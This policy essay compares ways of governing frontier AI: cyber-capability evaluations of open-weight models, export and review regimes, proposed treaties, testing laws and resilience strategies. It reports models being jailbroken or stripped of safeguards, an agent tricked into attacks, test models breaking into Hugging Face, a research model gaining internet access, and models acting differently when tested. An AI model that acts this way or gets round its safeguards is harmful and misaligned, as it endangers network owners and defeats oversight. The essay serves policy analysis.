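A lag in months does not show what an attacker could do with the weaker model. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined this in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working exploit for each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model. The final stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest closed models reached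 it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network and let it work until it had used 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
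| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Strongest US closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

They also listed several reasons for caution. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and had an attack path built into it. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' results reflect more capability than ordinary customers can use. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' scores.

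One success in ten attempts is also a very rough measurement, statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. An attacker can tolerate a low success rate where failure has no consequences, but on a well-monitored network the first failures might alert the defenders.

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The public knew from the assessment what to expect, but neither agency had the power to stop the release.

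### American companies and Chinese models

Legitimate users also turn to outside suppliers. For their November report, the House chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

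The chairmen compare this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than the equipment, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin.

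They are probably right about tracing, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers depends less on the supplier than Huawei's customers did, because the supplier can't switch the model off. The supplier can still withhold future versions, however. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Today's outside supply depends on decisions by a few companies and one government, and those decisions could change.

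Price explains most of this use, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not win these customers back by relaxing their limits on hacking. But because of this use, many legitimate users would already be familiar with the alternative if American models were broadly restricted.

### Attacks with open models and resold access

Criminals have noticed the same low prices. In AISI's tests, one full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

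On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how the attackers connected software made for authorised security testing to an AI model, which then searched continuously for weaknesses. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to this software and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

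Programs send requests to a hosted model through an API. A reseller opens API accounts, sometimes under false names, and sells access to people who could not or would not open their own. This undermines vetting, because the developer checks the reseller and never sees the actual user. But the developer can still notice harmful activity and close the account. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer could have seen the activity.

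The NCSC saw Artex more often than any other testing tool. Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. On December 5, Newsweek reported a further FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The House chairmen also cite an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in the early autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese testing tool with a DeepSeek model.

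These cases show that attackers already use models from other sources, but they are weaker evidence that limits on the strongest models have failed. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Finding a forgotten password or an unprotected connection doesn't require a frontier model. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

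### What a lead of a few months can do

Classifiers and account bans don't work on published weights, so the main safeguard left is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training. The House chairmen put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. Attackers often don't need to remove them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but the government testers had also met little resistance from Chinese models. If a developer discovers a problem after release, it can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

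Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. American developers use the same kind of trusted access, but for much longer.

A lead over open models shortens the time attackers have a dangerous capability and gives defenders time to prepare. For software, preparation means finding a flaw, writing a patch and getting users to install it. If these steps take one month, three months and one month, a five-month lead is just long enough. But a hospital that updates its machines once a year will be exposed long after the lead has ended.

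Mythos Preview's restricted release gave Project Glasswing's partners a head start, but GLM-5.3 arrived while most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched. Large organisations moved faster, so the head start was more valuable to them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

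Patching also creates a risk, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model used them to develop exploits for six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. In the most serious attack, a victim only had to load a web page. Mozilla can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but makers of industrial equipment have no such quick remedy because their customers rarely install updates.

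A pandemic allows much less correction. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, a record, and by then more than 1.5 million people had died. A five-month lead would not be enough to develop a vaccine even if scientists knew which virus to expect. Governments could use the time to stockpile masks or improve the screening of DNA orders, which would help against many pathogens. Otherwise, a lead in biology mainly delays the added risk from a dangerous model, which can still be worth a great deal if the possible harm is large enough.

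The length of that delay is also uncertain. AISI warns that its estimates for hacking can't be extended to other abilities, so open models could trail by more or less in biology. A biological attack would also require materials and laboratory skill, so some controls can be applied outside the model.

### Does restricting access make people less safe?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people toward unmonitored use. Users who lose access to a monitored service may turn to unofficial tools, foreign suppliers under weaker rules, or smuggled chips. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloadable weights are one of the few ways they can run advanced AI without relying on a foreign company. Gomes concludes that restricting these weights would make poorer countries more dependent without necessarily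 making anyone safer.

The argument about dependence is strong. The June 2026 shutdown showed that an American order could cut off allied governments and businesses within hours. Defenders can also be refused help, as happened when Hugging Face was responding to an attack and American models would not assist it but a Chinese model did.

The evidence that restriction drives dangerous use underground is weaker. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against company rules. Those employees were mostly breaking an office policy for convenience, and they often used hosted services whose developers could still see the requests. The survey is therefore little evidence of what a criminal would do after a model refused a request.

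Gomes also argues that closed models share the main weakness of open ones, because researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents through the company's customisation service. The experiment exposed a flaw, but OpenAI could screen customers' training data or withdraw the service, while Meta could do neither for the copies of Llama 2 that the same researchers altered.

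A column in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to secure their systems instead of restricting exports, in preparation for a time when everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Securing systems is sound advice whether or not restrictions work. But the largest open models are still too big for a desktop computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That would fill the memory of ten H200 chips. A criminal can rent that many, but has to find a provider that won't ask questions, and few people could run the model at home.

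Another problem with the argument is that a restriction can be useful even if it eventually fails. Defenders fixed serious flaws before an open model caught up with Mythos Preview. Whether a similar delay justifies keeping a future model from the public depends on how much defenders can fix before the delay ends and how many defenders the restriction shuts out.

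## Which plans for governing frontier AI meet these conditions?

A supervisor that decides how long to hold a model back, and from whom, must understand the model and be able to enforce its decision. Developers also need a reason to cooperate, because they know the most about what their models can do. By the end of 2026, the United States government had a good deal of expertise and considerable influence over developers, but that influence came mostly from informal pressure rather than law.

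### The voluntary federal review

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the main federal review. It directed officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count, let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

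The order's threshold covers only hacking. The government has wider expertise at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests for biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test since 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, which AI Law Wiki (2026) says allow testing in classified settings.

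Fortune (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and that the companies that met them at the White House agreed to it. Officials did not publish the framework, although the order had classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ..." a White House official told reporters, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

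Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who saw them could train a model to do well on them or to conceal an ability. Secrecy is harder to justify for the deadlines and procedures. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when officials previewed the framework, and that groups from the left and right jointly asked for its publication. A small company may not know that the rules apply to it, while large companies that have read them can plan releases around them.

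People also dispute whether the review is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that generally supports Democrats. *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also concluded in June that the administration had created a de facto licensing system. Its writer works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group with many conservative allies.

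Just Security argues that an openly mandatory system would need a legal basis that the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block a system without one. The administration has therefore obtained much of the effect of licensing without the published criteria and appeals that a licensing law would normally contain. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. A binding system would need a reliable government test of when a model becomes dangerous, and the order has officials building one.

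The companies made further promises on September 29, when leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with Trump, along with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. They agreed to adopt internal controls, have outside auditors assess them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

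The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and later agreed on deadlines with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

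Each company will pay the auditor that checks it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law determines what those auditors must examine and punishes false reports. The AI accord has no such rules yet.

### State, European and Chinese rules

American states have passed binding laws, mostly about disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws give officials information they would otherwise lack, but the penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

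The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026), so there is little evidence yet of how well the Commission will use them. Its authority over a developer outside Europe depends on how much that developer values European customers.

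China has a compulsory check before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessment mainly covers what a service might output, including forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model that is good at hacking can pass, and the rules don't govern what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

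Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the American leaders despite this requirement. This is some evidence that a compulsory step before release need not cripple an AI industry, although checking for political content may be quicker than testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Who has a reason to cooperate?

The law firm Steptoe advises that joining the federal review, though voluntary, "comes with incentives". A developer can find out early whether its model is likely to count as covered, and cooperating reduces the risk of a sudden shutdown like Anthropic's. Chinese companies cannot lawfully offer a public service at home without filing.

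The American incentives depend partly on fear, which makes them less stable than the research grants that kept biologists following the gene-splicing rules of the 1970s. Biologists could read those rules and know what would happen if they complied, but an AI developer that cooperates with a secret framework can't be sure the government will leave it alone.

The incentives are also weak outside the largest American companies. Developers that publish their weights gain little from early government access, and foreign developers may gain nothing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American release limits could help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Defenders have a good reason to submit to checks, because vetted programmes give them better tools than the public gets, but a company that only wants a cheap customer-service model has no such reason.

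### Failures inside the developer

Most past regimes supervised the people who used a technology. Uranium stays in storage until someone moves it, and thalidomide harms nobody until someone takes it. But an AI system can take actions its developer never intended, even before it has any customers. The nearest precedent is the high-containment laboratory, where an accident can begin inside the institution that is supposed to prevent it. Unlike a virus, however, an AI model can plan, and it may find a way around a barrier to finish its task.

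The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such a failure, because OpenAI was still testing the models that did it. Checking customers' identities could not have prevented it. The 30-day review might not have either, because it comes before release to trusted partners, and a developer may have been running a model internally for much longer. By September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Anthropic had disclosed another hacking incident, "the fourth of its kind".

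OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after another failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

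OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped work at its own expense and repaired its controls, as one would hope when errors are recoverable. But outsiders learned what happened mainly from OpenAI, and no law required the company to stop.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a similar weakness at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability will provide less reassurance as the models improve.

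METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on published reports would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favorably. This supports giving outside reviewers confidential access, as the September accord could do if the auditors get enough freedom.

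Current law does little to regulate developers' internal use of their own models. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. Most other duties begin when a company offers a model to someone else. To close the gap, a supervisor would have to see which experiments a developer is running, what its models can access and who can shut them down.

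### An international halt

Some researchers think no supervisor could make the most advanced AI safe enough to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to stop its development, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The institute considers human extinction a likely result of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The researchers argue that nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals, and that a failure might leave no one able to correct it. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters.

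A pause by one country alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and the gap has probably narrowed since. They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would attract other countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions if necessary.

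The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but the limit is well below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading model of early 2025. Governments would locate AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

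If one H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 16 perform about 8 × 10¹⁵.

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years

Someone with the largest permitted private cluster could secretly exceed the approval threshold in two weeks but would need about four years to reach the prohibited size. This protection lasts only while powerful AI requires that much computing. Better algorithms would reduce the requirement, so the draft would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

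The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. It resembles the ban on biological weapons, under which the Soviet Union hid a huge programme. AI research needs less specialised equipment than that programme did, and a useful idea may look like ordinary computer science. Scher and colleagues can reply that a secret group would still need chips to turn its ideas into a powerful system, and that each superpower would use its own intelligence services as well as inspectors. This reply is fairly convincing for large training projects, but it becomes less so as algorithms improve and chips spread, which is also why Scher and colleagues want an agreement soon.

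They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and some governments might abuse enforcement powers. Their case depends on the risk being large enough to outweigh these drawbacks. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, and a year later there was still no sign of such a treaty between the United States and China.

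### Binding tests before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a less drastic restriction in a June 2026 essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential". The government would require frontier models to pass safety tests, as it does for airplanes and drugs, and could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that automate AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Outside auditors would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to Coin Insider. Anthropic published a regulatory framework with the essay, and a second framework on job losses, which it said it would support with significant funding (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

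The main argument for compulsory tests is that a developer keeps the profit from an early release while everyone shares the danger, so the developer should not be the only one to judge whether a model is safe to release. Testing has to come before release because nobody can recall published weights. The plan assumes that testers can recognise a dangerous model in the time they have. Drug reviewers assess a product for a stated use, with trial results from patients, but AI testers have to guess at uses nobody has tried, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

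Congress had three major proposals of this kind by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Control over release | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
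| MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release | Full licensing for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | Tests before internal use, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for harm to third parties |

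The SAFE draft responds most directly to failures inside developers. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it, and its liability rule could apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The draft may not pass quickly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as setting uniform national standards. Its Republican sponsor has not formally joined the revised version.

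Even if the SAFE draft passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost at once. A law passed in June 2025 with the same delay would take effect in December 2026, several generations of models later.

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Exempting small developers, or paying for their tests with public money, would reduce that problem. A more serious objection is that politicians will misuse the power to block a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that whichever administration inherits a regulatory choke point will use it as a political tool. It prefers that developers voluntarily show their models to CAISI a few weeks before release. The Center for American Progress fears similar abuse under the present arrangement, such as an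 administration secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

Supporters of legislation can answer that the government has already exercised this power, and that a statute could limit it. The Center for American Progress wants officials to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possible congressional override. Clear criteria and deadlines would also make a testing law easier to defend in court than the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged. But the new law would have to replace the informal methods, because if officials could still shut down a model with an export-control letter, Congress would have given them a second way to abuse power.

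### Protective technology first

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety features for a risky technology, defences against it and less dangerous substitutes. For example, wind and solar power can replace some of the fossil fuels that warm the climate.

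The argument depends on timing. Suppose a dangerous capability will become widely available in month 6 and the defence will be ready in month 14. People are exposed for eight months:

exposed period = date of defence − date of danger = 14 − 6 = 8 months

Finishing the defence three months sooner reduces the gap to five months, and delaying the danger by another five months closes it. A temporary restriction is therefore more useful when governments use the extra time to work on defences, and a short delay may be enough if the defence is nearly ready.

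Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) called "d/acc", for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. He favors technologies that protect people without giving a central authority power over them, such as secure software, vaccines and air filters that remove viruses. Buterin relies less on delay than Sandbrink and colleagues because he distrusts whoever would impose it. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he nevertheless suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. He would first try making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm.

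Both plans assume that someone can identify protective technologies in advance, which is difficult with dual-use tools. An AI system that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and most of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported to open-source projects remained unpatched in November 2026. Supporters can address this by favoring technologies that are harder to turn into weapons, such as air filters, which don't help anyone spread a virus, or automatic patching, which is more clearly protective than a tool that only finds flaws.

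The June 2026 order adopts part of this approach. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. People can support these measures without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. However, the measures depend on the owners of old machines installing the patches, which the government cannot ensure merely by paying for research.

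### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, reject the goal of keeping powerful AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the Internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to spread through the economy. An invention doesn't change much until people redesign work around it, and people in safety-critical fields adopt it slowly. They think society will therefore have time to adjust if governments build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it.

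They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because governments would have to restrict developers everywhere, and dangerous in itself, because it could leave society relying on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone at once. They would also put the main defences against misuse outside the model. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request may not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email service can examine the sender, links and pattern of messages.

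The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. But slow adoption can make people less safe. A criminal can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may take a year to replace a vulnerable system. If attackers adopt AI much faster than defenders do, society does not get the time promised in the argument.

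Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is a reason to help the hospital, since an attacker will eventually find another model. That answer works for damage people can repair, but less well for an engineered pandemic, which might kill many people even in a well-prepared country before its defences took effect. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would still help against any pandemic, engineered or natural.

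Later, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and several forecasters who consider superintelligence possible within years agreed that AI weaker than "strong AGI" would behave like a normal technology, and that strong AGI would not if companies deployed it soon. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and more government capacity to track the industry. Their main dispute is therefore about how likely a sudden advance is. A government that is unsure can build resilience while it watches for signs of one.

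### Open release

People who favor publishing model weights cite the resilience argument and a concern about power. Anyone can study an open model, adapt it to a neglected language or run it where no foreign government can switch it off. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. They found too little research to measure that risk for most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

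The marginal test is sensible, but once one developer publishes a dangerous model, the test can justify every later release of a model with similar ability, because each adds little risk. The decision that matters is therefore the first release, which is irreversible and comes before anyone has seen how people will misuse the model.

Advocates of openness can answer much of this objection by proposing staged release. A developer could let outside testers examine a model, give defenders early access and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. It could also filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. These steps would preserve most of the benefits of openness for models a little behind the frontier. But someone would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, so open release would still need a capable supervisor.

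### The strategies against the seven conditions

The ratings below assess each strategy in its usual form. "Needed" means the strategy would probably fail without the condition, and "helpful" means it would still work without the condition, but less well. For a halt, "separable uses" means being able to distinguish prohibited training from permitted activity. For protective technology, it means being able to identify which tools mainly help defenders.

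| Condition | Does it hold in December 2026? | International halt | Binding tests | Protective technology first | Resilience | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable uses | Partly: some harmful requests stand out, but much cyber work looks alike | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Control point | Partly: chips and data centers, but not published weights | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed |
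| Visible use | Partly: developers see hosted use, but outsiders see little of internal use | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |
| Capable supervisor | Partly: strong expertise, but US authority is unsettled and EU powers are new | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Reason to stay inside | Partly: strong for large US developers and vetted defenders, weak for others | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed |
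| Weak outside supply | No: open models follow within months | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed |
| Recoverable errors | Partly: people can patch software, but cannot undo a pandemic | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
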